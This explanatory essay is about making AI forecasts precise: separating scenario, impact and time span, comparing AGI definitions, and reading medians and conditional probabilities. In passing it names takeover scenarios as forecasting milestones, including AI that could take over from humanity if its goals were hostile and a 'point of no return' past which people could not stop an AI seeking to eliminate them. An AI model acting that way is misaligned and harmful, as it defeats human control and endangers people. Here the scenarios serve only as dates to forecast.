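# Stating the scenario, the impact and the time span in forecasts about AI

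## What a forecast about AI has to state

"AGI is two years away" is a typical forecast about artificial intelligence (AI). AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most cognitive work. Company heads, computer scientists, economists and professional forecasters all publish such predictions, and officials and investors use them to plan. The predicted dates can differ by decades, sometimes because the forecasters hold opposite beliefs about the technology and sometimes because they have dated different events. In the second case, they might agree if they noticed the difference.

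A listener cannot tell from the sentence which system would count. RAND and Centre for Future Generations (2025), two policy research bodies, use "AGI" for systems that "match or exceed humans at most economically useful cognitive work"; other definitions require more or less. The listener also cannot tell whether the system only has to exist, perhaps inside the company that built it, or has to be in use. The speaker has not said what would follow for jobs, growth or safety, or whether the claim is nearly certain or an even bet.

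A forecast that gives a number of years also has to state its start date. In 2023 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, said on a podcast that a model able to come across as a generally well-educated person in an hour's conversation "could happen in two or three years". A comment under the online essay *The case for AGI by 2030* quotes the remark. That period ended in 2026, and repeating the phrase without its date changes the forecast, because readers will count from the wrong year.

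### The parts of a complete forecast

A complete forecast includes a scenario, an impact and a time span. It also includes a probability and the condition under which that probability holds. The examples below use invented figures and together make up one forecast about office clerks.

| Part | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | A described course of events that the forecaster assumes or gives a probability to | By the end of 2028, firms can buy software that does nine tenths of a clerk's tasks |
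| Impact | A change in the world outside the AI system | The United States has at least a quarter fewer clerical jobs |
| Time span | The period the forecast covers, with its start and end | From the end of 2028 to the end of 2032 |
| Probability | How likely the forecaster thinks the impact is | 40% |
| Condition | What has to be true for the probability to hold | The software arrives as described, and no new law stops firms from using it |

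Describing a scenario is different from predicting it. *Defining scenario* (2018), a review of the literature on scenario planning, concludes that planners use the word to mean a possible and plausible story about the future, one of a set of alternatives. *Scenario forecasting*, a textbook chapter from OTexts, points out that each story in the set may be improbable, whereas other methods of expert judgement aim at the likely outcome. A writer who wants readers to take a scenario as a prediction therefore has to give it a numerical probability. The scenario also needs an operational definition, meaning one precise enough that observers could agree whether the event has happened. For the clerk software, the definition would specify which tasks count, who checks the work and how many errors are acceptable.

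Forecasters need to state the impact separately from the scenario, because people can accept the same scenario and expect very different results. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Rob Wiblin considers an AI laboratory that replaces all its staff with AI. Research might then go only twice as fast, if computing power becomes the bottleneck, or it might go ten or twenty times as fast, and Wiblin does not claim to know which. A forecaster can still give a date for a capability alone, as long as nobody mistakes it for the date of the impact.

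An AI timeline is a person's probability distribution over when a named AI milestone will arrive, although in conversation people usually reduce it to one number. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it, or in which its effects accelerate sharply. Someone can expect takeoff to start late and finish within months, or to start soon and last a decade, so "ten years" is unclear unless the speaker says which events begin and end that period.

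A probability is more precise as a number than in words. In 2026, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* put the chance of full automation of AI research and development by the end of 2028 at a bit below 30%, up from around 15%. Wiblin, speaking in July 2026, used words to describe the likelihood of much the same event: it would be a shock in 2026, "imaginable" in 2027 and "plausible" in 2028. A reader cannot tell whether "plausible" means more or less than 30%. Numbers also make it possible to score accuracy over many forecasts, which is how superforecasters, people with a proven record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments, earned that record.

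The clerk example is a conditional forecast, which covers what happens if a stated scenario comes true. The 40% is the chance that clerical jobs will fall by a quarter if the software arrives. An unconditional forecast would take all scenarios into account, and its figure could differ because the software may never arrive and the jobs may disappear for other reasons. Forecasters often don't state such conditions, but Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) state theirs near the start of *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. They largely assume that investment in AI will continue and the systems will keep improving, even if at varying rates. They also list developments that could make this assumption false, including a technical plateau, tighter credit, public backlash and regulation.

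### Capability, adoption and impact

Suppose a company builds software that can do a clerk's work. That is a capability, and it exists whether or not anyone buys the software. Adoption, which economists also call diffusion, happens when firms hand clerical work over to the software. A fall in the number of clerical jobs is an impact. Firms may need years to get from each stage to the next, because they have to connect the software to their records, find out where it fails and reorganise the office around it. They may also keep the clerks and give them other work.

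What AI could do, how much people use it and what impact it has can differ widely. *Labor market impacts*, published by Anthropic in March 2026, cites an estimate that large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, could in theory help with 90% of the tasks in office and administrative jobs. The study compares this estimate with records of how people use Anthropic's model, Claude, at work. Fortune (2026) reported that actual use in most sectors was only a fraction of what was feasible. According to the trade publication HR Dive, the study found no systematic increase in unemployment among highly exposed workers. The size of the gap between feasible and actual use is uncertain, because the 90% figure doesn't come from testing working software and the usage records cover only one company's product.

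Such a gap may arise because firms are slow to adopt what already works, or because the measure of capability is too generous. *How close is AI to taking my job* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, leans towards the second explanation in discussing GDPval, a test that OpenAI built from realistic tasks in many occupations. Models reached parity with industry experts soon after the test's release, but economic effects stayed muted, and Epoch AI concludes that the test does not fully reflect the work. A forecaster who reads "parity with experts" as "ready to replace experts" has not checked whether the test reflects the work or whether firms will adopt the models.

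Sarma and colleagues similarly distinguish between the first existence of a capability, its operational deployment and the onset of societal transformation. They observe that computer scientists typically forecast the existence of a capability, while economists forecast its effects on the economy. A researcher who predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist who predicts "no major labor impact until 2045" may therefore both be right.

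Researchers disagree about how long it will take for AI capabilities to have an impact. American factories adopted electricity two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector, but ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, and Sarma and colleagues warn against assuming that the old delays will recur. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton expect it to take decades. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they distinguish between inventing new AI methods, developing products and deciding to adopt those products, and argue that each happens at its own speed.

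Some impacts can occur before AI is widely adopted. A single group can do serious damage with a model that is good at breaking into computer systems, even if hardly anyone else uses it. Sarma and colleagues therefore want safety and security measures to respond to capabilities, while labour and education policy can respond to observed economic effects.

A forecaster's choice of term often implicitly determines which stage the date refers to. Transformative AI is defined by the size of its effect on the world, not by its abilities. Holden Karnofsky's original 2016 definition requires a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. A date for transformative AI is therefore a date for an impact, while a date for AGI is usually for a capability. This usage is not strict. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) that one well-known definition of AGI,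 which requires systems to outperform humans at most economically valuable work, really describes the state of the world.

### Two meanings of "time horizon"

A time horizon usually means how far ahead someone is looking. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, instead defines it as the length of task at which an AI system should succeed at a given rate, often 50%. Task length is measured by how long a human expert needs. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, was about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

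The figure measures the length of tasks by how long they take people. AI systems usually finish such tasks much faster, so it does not show how long a model can work unattended. One of the measure's main authors also cautioned, in a note that METR (2026) published, that the figure does not mean anyone can hand over every task below that length, because some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. Most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and the same method gives results 40 to 100 times lower for work that requires a model to operate a computer by sight.

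The two meanings of "time horizon" can make a forecast confusing. Redwood Research expected that by the end of 2026 AI would have a time horizon of "years to decades" on certain software tasks that are easy to check. The forecast is for the end of 2026, and "years to decades" is how long the tasks would take a person. Using "time span" for the period a forecast covers and "task length" for METR's measure avoids the confusion.

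### How people talk past one another

Two people who argue about when AI will "arrive" may be thinking of different events, stages, periods, parts of a probability distribution or background conditions.

The easiest mismatch between forecasts to spot, once someone asks, is that they predict different events. In 2025 Clearer Thinking collected statements from the heads of three AI companies. Amodei was confident of "very powerful capabilities" within two to three years, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind forecast AGI in three to five, and Sam Altman of OpenAI thought that superintelligence might come within "thousands of days". Two thousand days is about five and a half years, but Altman's later date doesn't show that he expected slower progress, because superintelligence means AI far beyond human ability and is a harder milestone. Forecasters can also mean different events by "AGI". The policy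 researcher Helen Toner noted in 2026 that serious people were claiming AGI had already been achieved while others placed it a decade or more away. In one such exchange, recorded in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Dean Ball said that Claude Opus 4.5 basically was AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition, and Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter, was among those who objected.

People confuse stages when one person predicts when AI will have a capability and the other predicts when that capability will be adopted or have an impact, as with the predictions for 2030 and 2045 above.

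The terms "near-term" and "long-term" often conceal confusion about time periods. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, found that writers on AI ethics used them sometimes for how advanced the AI is and sometimes for when its effects are felt, and mixed in how certain or extreme the effects would be. Yet today's systems can have effects that last for generations, for instance on inequality or privacy norms. Prunkl and Whittlestone also describe a dispute involving this confusion. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued against Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI by citing a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on it arriving soon.

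A single date can also refer to different points in the same distribution. The post *What do you mean by a two year AGI timeline* guesses that most people mean the median, the date by which AGI is more likely than not to have arrived. A story may instead follow the single most likely course of events, as *AI 2027* did, even though Kokotajlo's and Lifland's own medians were later than the story's dates. Unstated conditions also shift dates. A forecaster who sets aside the possibility of a war or a lasting ban on AI development will name an earlier date than one who includes it, even if the two agree about the technology.

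Several of these confusions can occur at once. *What Are the Real Questions in AI?* contrasts two predictions from 2023. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave a 15% chance that by 2030 there would be an AI able to build a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures all of the sun's energy output. The economist Tyler Cowen guessed that advanced AI would add 0.25 to 0.5 percentage points to annual growth in the United States. Christiano gave a probability that a capability would exist by a certain year, while Cowen gave a best guess about an impact without naming a year. The essay treats these as rival views of the future. Christiano and Cowen probably do disagree, but Christiano left an 85% chance that no such AI would exist by 2030, and in that case Cowen's guess could come true without contradicting Christiano's forecast.

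Whether people disagree less once they state the scenario, the impact and the time span is an empirical question. They may find that they were arguing only because of a vague word, or that the word had hidden a real dispute. For example, three people who all expect "AGI by 2030" may find that they agree on very little once they spell out what they mean.

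## Conceptual analysis: which event is being forecast

A forecaster who writes "AGI by 2030" is using a definition of AGI, stated or not, that determines what would have to happen by 2030. Some current definitions require only an ability. Others also require the system to be cheaper than a human worker, or depend on its adoption or its effect on the world.

### Five definitions compared

| Definition | What has to be true | Kind of threshold | Do current systems meet it? |
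|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's "Competent AGI" | A system matches at least the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks | Ability | Disputed |
| Psychometric definition | A system scores 100% on tests of ten mental abilities, set at the level of a well-educated adult | Ability | GPT-5 scored 57% in 2025 |
| OpenAI's charter | Highly autonomous systems outperform humans at most economically valuable work | Ability, though some readers infer adoption | Disputed |
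| High-level machine intelligence | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Ability and cost | No |
| Transformative AI | AI brings about a change as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution | Effect | No |

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) reviews nine earlier definitions and then proposes Google DeepMind's scale. The scale grades how well a system performs tasks separately from how many kinds of task it can perform at that level. An "Emerging" system is roughly as good as an unskilled person, a "Competent" one matches the median adult with the relevant skill, and an "Expert" one reaches the 90th percentile. The scale leaves out physical tasks but includes learning new skills. A system reaches a level once someone has demonstrated the required ability, even if nobody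 deploys it, because legal and social obstacles can delay the deployment of a capable system.

Morris and colleagues think that most earlier definitions correspond to Competent AGI, but that OpenAI's corresponds to "Exceptional" AGI, two levels higher. Two people who accept the scale could therefore still use "AGI" for different levels and forecast different dates. Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT and its rivals as Emerging AGI in September 2023, but *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) wrongly reports that they denied current systems any level of genuine AGI.

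*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) bases its definition on psychometrics, the science of mental testing. It divides cognition into ten areas, each worth 10% of the total score, following a theory that underlies most major intelligence tests. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, 3 out of 10 for speed, and none for storing new long-term memories.

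The total does not show how soon AGI will arrive, though it is easy to read it that way. A system could reach 90% and still be unable to store any long-term memories. The date of AGI would then depend on when somebody solved that one problem, however fast the total had risen before. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that the score does not directly predict automation or economic diffusion.

Google DeepMind has since proposed its own test-based approach in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). The paper also lists ten mental faculties, but reports a separate result for each one instead of a total. Speed makes up a tenth of the score in the psychometric definition, while Burnell and colleagues measure it separately from the ten faculties because it depends partly on hardware. "Human level" can also refer to different comparison groups. Burnell and colleagues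 would compare AI with a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school, while Morris and colleagues compare it with adults who have the skill in question, which is usually a harder standard. Burnell and colleagues don't yet rate any system because they consider existing tests inadequate, especially for attention, learning, social understanding and a system's knowledge of its own thinking.

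OpenAI's charter, read literally, sets a threshold of ability. Morris and colleagues point out that it also seems to imply deployment, since a system that nobody uses produces no economic value. The company reportedly agreed on a very different test with its investor Microsoft. Their contract treated AGI as a system that could make $100 billion in profits, according to the essay *agi (disambiguation)*, which relies on reporting by The Information. A company might earn that much from a product with narrow abilities, or fail to earn it from a general one because competitors cut their prices.

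The definition of high-level machine intelligence comes from a large survey of AI researchers, cited in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026). Software that does a lawyer's work perfectly but costs more than the lawyer would meet a threshold based only on ability, but its cost would keep it from meeting this definition. Karnofsky deliberately left room in the definition of transformative AI for systems that lack many human abilities, provided their effect is large enough. Sarma and colleagues note that forecasters often quantify that effect, for example as a tenfold acceleration in economic growth.

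### Whether AGI is already here

In February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego argued in *Nature* that current large language models are AGI. They start from what people accept as evidence of intelligence in one another. According to Johnson, who described the article for the university, they sort this evidence into three tiers. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The middle tier, which leading models have reached, includes gold-medal performance at olympiads and doctoral-level problem-solving in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discoveries, which Chen and colleagues do not require because few humans would meet that standard.

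They also reject several conditions that others set, and hold that a general intelligence may make mistakes, lack a body and work quite differently from a human brain. They regard speed, efficiency and profitability as possible results of intelligence, not as part of its definition. Their definition therefore excludes the profit threshold in OpenAI's contract and conflicts with the psychometric definition, under which a slow system cannot score 100%.

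In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus reply that Chen and colleagues have changed the meaning of AGI. They argue that the term originally meant competence that holds up in unfamiliar conditions, while benchmarks test narrow skills that developers can train for. They also think it matters how a system arrives at its answers. In one experiment, models and people often gave news sources the same reliability ratings, but when the evidence was thin, the people tended to withhold judgement while the models answered confidently. Part of the reply has aged badly, because they play down AI's proofs of isolated problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and AI systems have since proved much harder results.

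The two sides disagree partly about the meaning of a word. Chen and colleagues judge a system by its performance, while their critics also consider the process that produced it, so both could watch a model do the same work and reach opposite verdicts. Whether models can cope with unfamiliar problems is a factual question, though, and there is newer evidence on it. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) includes results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which an AI explores unfamiliar environments and must infer the goal without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard testing software and 99.9% with software that preserves its reasoning from one step to the next. In 2025, the best competition entry on an earlier ARC-AGI test scored 24%. The new scores are strong evidence that a model can handle unfamiliar problems, but they don't show how reliable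 it would be in an office.

After Astra's release, Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there". The AGI Society notes that neither defined AGI. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) calls human-level intelligence a "grab bag of abilities" and concludes that AI has it in one sense but not in another.

A typical claim is that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Aguilera Briones checked this claim against several families of definitions. It held under definitions based on task performance but failed under psychometric definitions, capability scales and definitions based on how efficiently a system learns new skills. The claim could not be settled under economic definitions, for lack of evidence that AI had replaced workers. One person did all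 the scoring, with evidence from 2024 and 2025, and Astra's results might change the result for learning new skills. The comparison still shows that a person can announce AGI, or deny it, by choosing a definition. Neither Chen and colleagues nor their critics suggest that AI already does every task more cheaply than people, or that it has changed the world as much as the industrial revolution did.

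### Scott Alexander's diffusion gap

A forecaster can avoid some of this confusion by giving separate dates for ability and adoption. For example, the blogger Scott Alexander's *My AI Opinions* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and the "diffusion gap" as the time from then until AI actually does half of them. It also defines other gaps that start at AGI and gives probabilities for each.

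| Period | What ends it | 25% chance | 50% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Until AGI | AI can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | By 2027 | By 2034 | By 2045 |
| Diffusion gap | AI does half of knowledge-work jobs | Under 3 years | Under 10 years | None given |
| Superhuman gap | AI is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields | Under 1 year | Under 4 years | Under 10 years |
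| "Bostromian superintelligence" gap | AI in control of laboratories and factories could advance technology by a century in one year | Under 2 years | Under 10 years | Under 50 years |

Alexander's ten-year median for the diffusion gap starts from an estimate that the personal computer took about 20 years to go from being invaluable in most jobs to being used in most of them. AI has spread faster so far, and it might manage its own adoption by doing the work of the IT department that a firm would otherwise have to hire, though regulation could slow it down. Alexander gives no 75% figure because by then other changes would have made the idea of diffusion obsolete. The superhuman gap has a shorter median, so Alexander expects that AI will probably surpass the best human minds before AI of ordinary human ability has finished spreading through the economy.

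Stating the two stages separately lets critics say exactly what they disagree with. Someone who agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that the effects of AI will take decades could accept all of Alexander's figures for AGI and object only to the ten years. If Alexander had published a single date for "when AI takes over knowledge work", the same critic would not know whether to argue about the technology or about offices and regulators.

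Alexander's definitions still leave open what the AI may cost, how many errors it may make, and whether the 90% refers to today's jobs or to those that exist when the AI arrives. Other forecasters have predicted when AI will be able to replace 99% of "current" fully remote jobs, a wording that keeps the target fixed as new occupations appear. "Intelligent enough" is also ambiguous. Alexander believes that AI is already smart enough in a certain sense but is held back by confusion, hallucination and a lack of initiative, so the forecast makes sense only if it refers to AI that has overcome those faults. Alexander's most likely scenario measures adoption across all jobs, more than half of which AI automates by the late 2030s, whereas the diffusion gap concerns only knowledge work.

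### Choosing an event to date

Zach Stein-Perlman is unsure which event an AI timeline should forecast. Stein-Perlman considers "AGI" a poor choice because the term is vague and because people care more about how capable a system is than about how general it is. High-level machine intelligence, meaning that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, is clearer but would probably come too late. The developments that most concern forecasters may already have happened by then.

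Transformative AI has a different problem, because its definition does not make clear which year to name. Suppose the AI of 2025 would have transformed the economy within ten years if all progress had stopped, and the AI of 2026 would do it within one. The 2026 systems bring about the transformation, but the 2025 systems were already capable of it. The date also depends on laws, investment and much else besides the AI.

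Stein-Perlman suggests that a good target should track something people care about and be easy to forecast. It might also help if the target were simple or concrete, and if it depended only on the AI and not on the state of the world. These criteria conflict. The psychometric score is fairly concrete and depends only on the AI, but nobody knows what would change in the world if a system reached 100%. Transformative AI matters to everyone, but it isn't concrete and it depends on the state of the world. Alexander's version of AGI is a compromise because it concerns an ability but measures it by jobs.

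The events that matter most for a decision can be the hardest to forecast. Alexander also estimates when humanity would reach a "point of no return", after which people would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI whose goal was to eliminate them. Anyone working to prevent that outcome would want to know the date. But the date depends on how capable AI becomes, how widely people use it and how well they can coordinate. Alexander describes the estimate as a "hand-wavey attempt to multiply some of the others". Stein-Perlman adds that people may lose their influence gradually, in which case there would be no single date to predict.

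The choice of event affects policy as well as forecasts. Sarma and colleagues describe 2024 exercises in which participants acted out a response to advanced AI. The participants' recommendations varied greatly with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

### "Near-term" and "long-term"

The labels "near-term" and "long-term" can also obscure which event is being forecast. Prunkl and Whittlestone found that they bundle together differences in capability, the timing of the impact, certainty and extremity. An issue can be near-term on some of these scales and long-term on others. If someone used a present-day model to help develop a biological weapon, the capability would be current and the impact soon, but the danger would be uncertain and extreme.

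Separating the four helps clarify the dispute between Etzioni and Bostrom. Etzioni's survey was about capability, while Bostrom's warning was mainly about extremity, because superhuman AI might do irreversible harm. Both could have accepted that such AI was far off and the danger uncertain, and still disagreed about whether an uncertain but extreme danger deserves work decades in advance. Another survey about dates could not have settled that disagreement.

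"Short" and "long" timelines have also changed their meaning. The philosopher Toby Ord, drawing on an essay by Helen Toner, notes in *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, 2026) that before ChatGPT, people with short timelines expected AGI in perhaps 10 to 20 years, and people with long timelines saw no sign that it would come within 30. Now 10 to 20 years counts as long. A researcher who has said "about fifteen years" throughout has gone from having short timelines to having long ones, while the predicted date has moved later each year.

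### Whether to keep vague terms

Ord defends words such as "AGI" by comparing AGI to a cloud around a mountain and superintelligence to the clear air above it. Hikers looking from a distance can talk about being inside the cloud and then above it. On the way up, the mist thickens so gradually that nobody can say when they entered. The words are still useful because they help the hikers prepare, by roping themselves together for the poor visibility and bringing cameras for the view from above. On this account, such terms help people plan from a distance but become much less useful near the boundary.

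By this reasoning, "AGI" is already becoming less useful as a forecasting target. Ord would set a higher bar for AGI than the *Nature* article does, but agrees that whether it has arrived is now debatable, and so forecasts transformative AI instead. Ord's rough examples are AI that could take over from humanity if its goals were hostile, AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or AI that has doubled the global rate of technological progress.

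These milestones are also vague, and they differ in kind. Being able to take over is a capability that nobody could safely test. Mass unemployment is an effect, and observers would need years to establish that it was permanent. Technological progress has no agreed unit, so people could argue about whether its rate had doubled. Ord also changes the definition. The first list joins the milestones with "or", but the forecast, with a median of 2038, leaves out unemployment and is for AI that could take over and is also doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. An event that requires both conditions cannot come earlier than one that requires only one of them, and it may come much later.

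Ord can answer that the loose definition of the milestone hardly matters for a forecast this wide. The central 80% of the distribution runs from 3 to 100 years, so a five-year difference between two readings of the milestone changes little for someone planning a career or a new field of research. The difference matters a great deal at the early end, because a government that wants to be ready in case transformative AI arrives within three years needs to know whether that means a dangerous system in a laboratory or a visible change in the economy.

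Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, want researchers to give up AGI as their overall aim. The shared term creates what they call an "illusion of consensus", in which people who want different things believe they are pursuing the same one. Outsiders may also assume that a system does something it was never built to do. The word "general" alone has at least eight meanings in machine learning, from doing many tasks to coping with unfamiliar data, and most papers leave it undefined. Choosing among such meanings also involves values. For example, a definition based on economic output ranks paid work above other things people might want from AI, even if it looks purely technical.

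Blili-Hamelin and colleagues concede that better definitions, such as Google DeepMind's levels, deal with some of the trouble. But they argue that "intelligence" and "generality" have acquired so much cultural meaning that people will go on projecting hopes and fears onto AGI however carefully a paper defines it. The reaction to Huang and Brockman supports this to some extent, since their announcements made news without a definition. Aguilera Briones gives another reason to doubt that the meaning will settle by itself. "Intelligence" is partly a term of praise, like "art", and more test results won't resolve disagreements about what deserves the praise.

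This argument is about what researchers should aim for, but it also applies to forecasts, because a prediction of an undefined event can never turn out wrong. However, the proposal to drop the word "AGI" is not enough to make forecasts precise, since Ord's milestones barely depend on the word and are still vague. If the field must have one overarching goal, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest the support and benefit of human beings, which is harder to date than AGI. Their call for highly specific goals is still sound, and it counts against Ord's milestones as much as against AGI.

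Sarma and colleagues keep the term "AGI" but ask forecasters to say exactly what they are predicting. They would also track several indicators, such as METR's task length, results on tests with private questions, and researchers' own reports of how much AI helps them, so that no single measure has to represent all of intelligence. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already take a similar approach to safety. Their frameworks call for stronger precautions when a model shows a specific dangerous capability, whether or not anyone would call the model AGI.

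Specific indicators can also be vague, though on a smaller scale. Sarma and colleagues propose that people who expect slow progress should reconsider if AI has "substantially automated" more than half of AI research. That could mean half of the working hours, half of the experiments or half of the ideas, and these might happen years apart. But forecasters can fix this indicator by choosing one of those measures, and a dispute about it does not affect the other indicators. "AGI" is harder to fix because people use the term for too many purposes.

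Specific indicators have a shorter useful life. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often reach their maximum scores within two years of release, so a list of indicators that works well for 2028 may be useless for 2045. A loosely worded effect, such as a doubling in the rate of technological progress, would still be worth predicting for 2045. Precise wording won't produce agreement in either near-term or long-term forecasts. Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions, even when they share a definition.

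## Probability arithmetic: what a date and a percentage leave out

Two forecasters who mean the same event can still misread each other's numbers. "2030" may be the year someone considers most likely, or the year by which they think the odds are even. A 10% chance of harm may come from someone who doubts that AI will progress quickly, or from someone who expects fast progress and thinks it will probably go well. The 10% may also cover a decade or a century. Forecasters can prevent most of these misunderstandings by giving a few more figures and doing some simple arithmetic.

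### Mode, median, mean and interval

Suppose a forecaster thinks that an AI milestone has a 30% chance of being reached in 2028, 25% in 2030, 20% in 2035 and 20% in 2050, and a 5% chance of never being reached. Real forecasts spread the chances over every year, but five outcomes are easier to follow.

The mode is the most likely year, here 2028. The median is the year by which the chance of arrival reaches 50%, here 2030, because the chances for 2028 and 2030 add up to 55%. An 80% interval usually runs from the year by which the chance of arrival reaches 10% to the year by which it reaches 90%, here from 2028 to 2050.

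A forecast that includes some chance of "never" has no ordinary mean, or average, date. Calculating a mean involves multiplying each year by its probability and adding up the results, but "never" is not a year. Treating it as infinitely far away makes the mean infinite, however small the chance. The forecaster can still calculate a mean for the cases in which the milestone does arrive, which falls between 2034 and 2035, but this figure depends heavily on the most distant dates. If the last 20% fell in 2100 instead of 2050, this mean would move to about 2045, while the mode and the median would stay the same. There is also no median date if the forecaster thinks the milestone will probably never arrive.

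Forecasts of AI milestones usually have this lopsided shape, with a median later than the mode. A milestone cannot arrive before today, but a war, a shortage of chips or an unsolved technical problem could delay it by decades. A forecaster who imagines every step going as expected will give a date near the mode, and allowing for delays moves the median later.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, published a distribution of this kind in early 2026 for the arrival of AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. As Toby Ord reports in the essay for Forethought, the mode was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance that such AI would exist by then. Quoting the mode alone would therefore give a date by which Kokotajlo thought such AI probably would not exist. The median was 2030, and the 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050.

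The median alone is also a poor summary. Ord thinks almost everyone would take "4 years" to mean roughly three to five, but Kokotajlo saw a 10% chance of arrival within one year and a 10% chance that it would take more than 25. Giving only the year of the median is imprecise too. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, a January 2026 post from Kokotajlo's forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, puts the median in December 2030, so a reader who saw only "2030" and assumed January would be off by almost a year. The group wrote the post partly because newspapers had compared its old mode with a new median.

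These figures went out of date quickly. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that by April the group's medians for this milestone had moved about a year and a half earlier. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave a 35–65% chance that the milestone would arrive before 2028, provided nobody deliberately slowed development by much. This does not show that the January forecast was wrong, since Kokotajlo's interval already included 2027. But a quoted median needs the date on which the forecaster gave it. Kokotajlo's was around 2050 in early 2020, and 2027 for about two years from December 2022.

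### "A few years" and "10 to 20 years"

Ord suspects that much of the disagreement about timelines comes from people describing different parts of similar distributions. People who promote or fear AI often say it could transform the world within a few years. They need not think this likely, only likely enough to matter. More conservative commentators reply that 10 to 20 years is more likely.

It can be true both that transformative AI could arrive within a few years and that it is more likely to take 10 to 20. Suppose the chance of its arriving is 15% within three years, 15% between then and the tenth year, 35% between the tenth and the twentieth, and 35% later or never. It is then more than twice as likely to arrive in the second decade as in the first three years. Ord says both statements are true of his own distribution, which gives transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving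 within five years.

These two claims do not both hold on every distribution, however. Ord divides Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast by American presidential terms: a 28% chance of arrival before the current term ends in January 2029, 35% in the next term, 13% in the one after that, and 24% later. Since about 10% lay more than 25 years away, only around 14% was left for 2037 to 2050. Kokotajlo could have accepted that AI might come in a few years, but would have had to reject the claim that 10 to 20 years was more likely. Ord and Kokotajlo were forecasting slightly different milestones, but their distributions also differ in a way that rewording would not remove.

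A debate in November 2026 shows how much the choice of summary matters. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel brought together Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil, who is known for longer timelines. According to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), they disagreed mainly about an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that one would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. They agreed that this was not a huge difference and that a serious plan was needed either way.

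Their central dates sound much further apart. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, while Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Part of that gap arises because these are different milestones, and the rest is real disagreement. But a government deciding whether to prepare for an intelligence explosion before 2029 needs the 20% and 50% probabilities, and hearing only "2040" could badly mislead it.

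### What one percentage combines

A percentage for harm from AI combines at least two beliefs, one about whether a scenario will happen and another about what would follow if it did. The law of total probability shows how they fit together:

Chance of harm = (chance of the scenario × chance of harm if it happens) + (chance that the scenario does not happen × chance of harm in that case)

The following example uses invented figures. The scenario is rapid AI progress by a certain date, and the harm is the same for both people.

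| | Person A | Person B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of rapid progress | 50% | 10% |
| Chance of harm if progress is rapid | 20% | 90% |
| Chance of harm otherwise | 2% | 2% |
| Calculation | (0.5 × 0.20) + (0.5 × 0.02) | (0.1 × 0.90) + (0.9 × 0.02) |
| Overall chance of harm | 11.0% | 10.8% |

A and B would give almost the same answer to a survey that asked only for the overall chance. But A thinks rapid progress is as likely as not and expects to come through it unharmed, while B thinks it is unlikely but would almost certainly end badly.

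Suppose new evidence convinces both A and B that rapid progress is 80% likely, and neither changes any other belief. A's overall figure rises from 11.0% to 16.4%, and B's rises from 10.8% to 72.4%. An observer who had seen only the first pair of numbers could not explain why the same news raised B's figure so much more than A's.

The reverse can also happen. A third person, C, agrees with A that rapid progress would carry a 20% chance of harm but, like B, gives rapid progress only a 10% chance. C's overall figure is 3.8%, roughly a third of A's. A and C might argue about whether AI is dangerous when they disagree only about how fast it will improve. These figures are invented, so they can't show how often real forecasters differ in these ways. Measuring that would require studies in which forecasters estimate the scenario and the harm separately.

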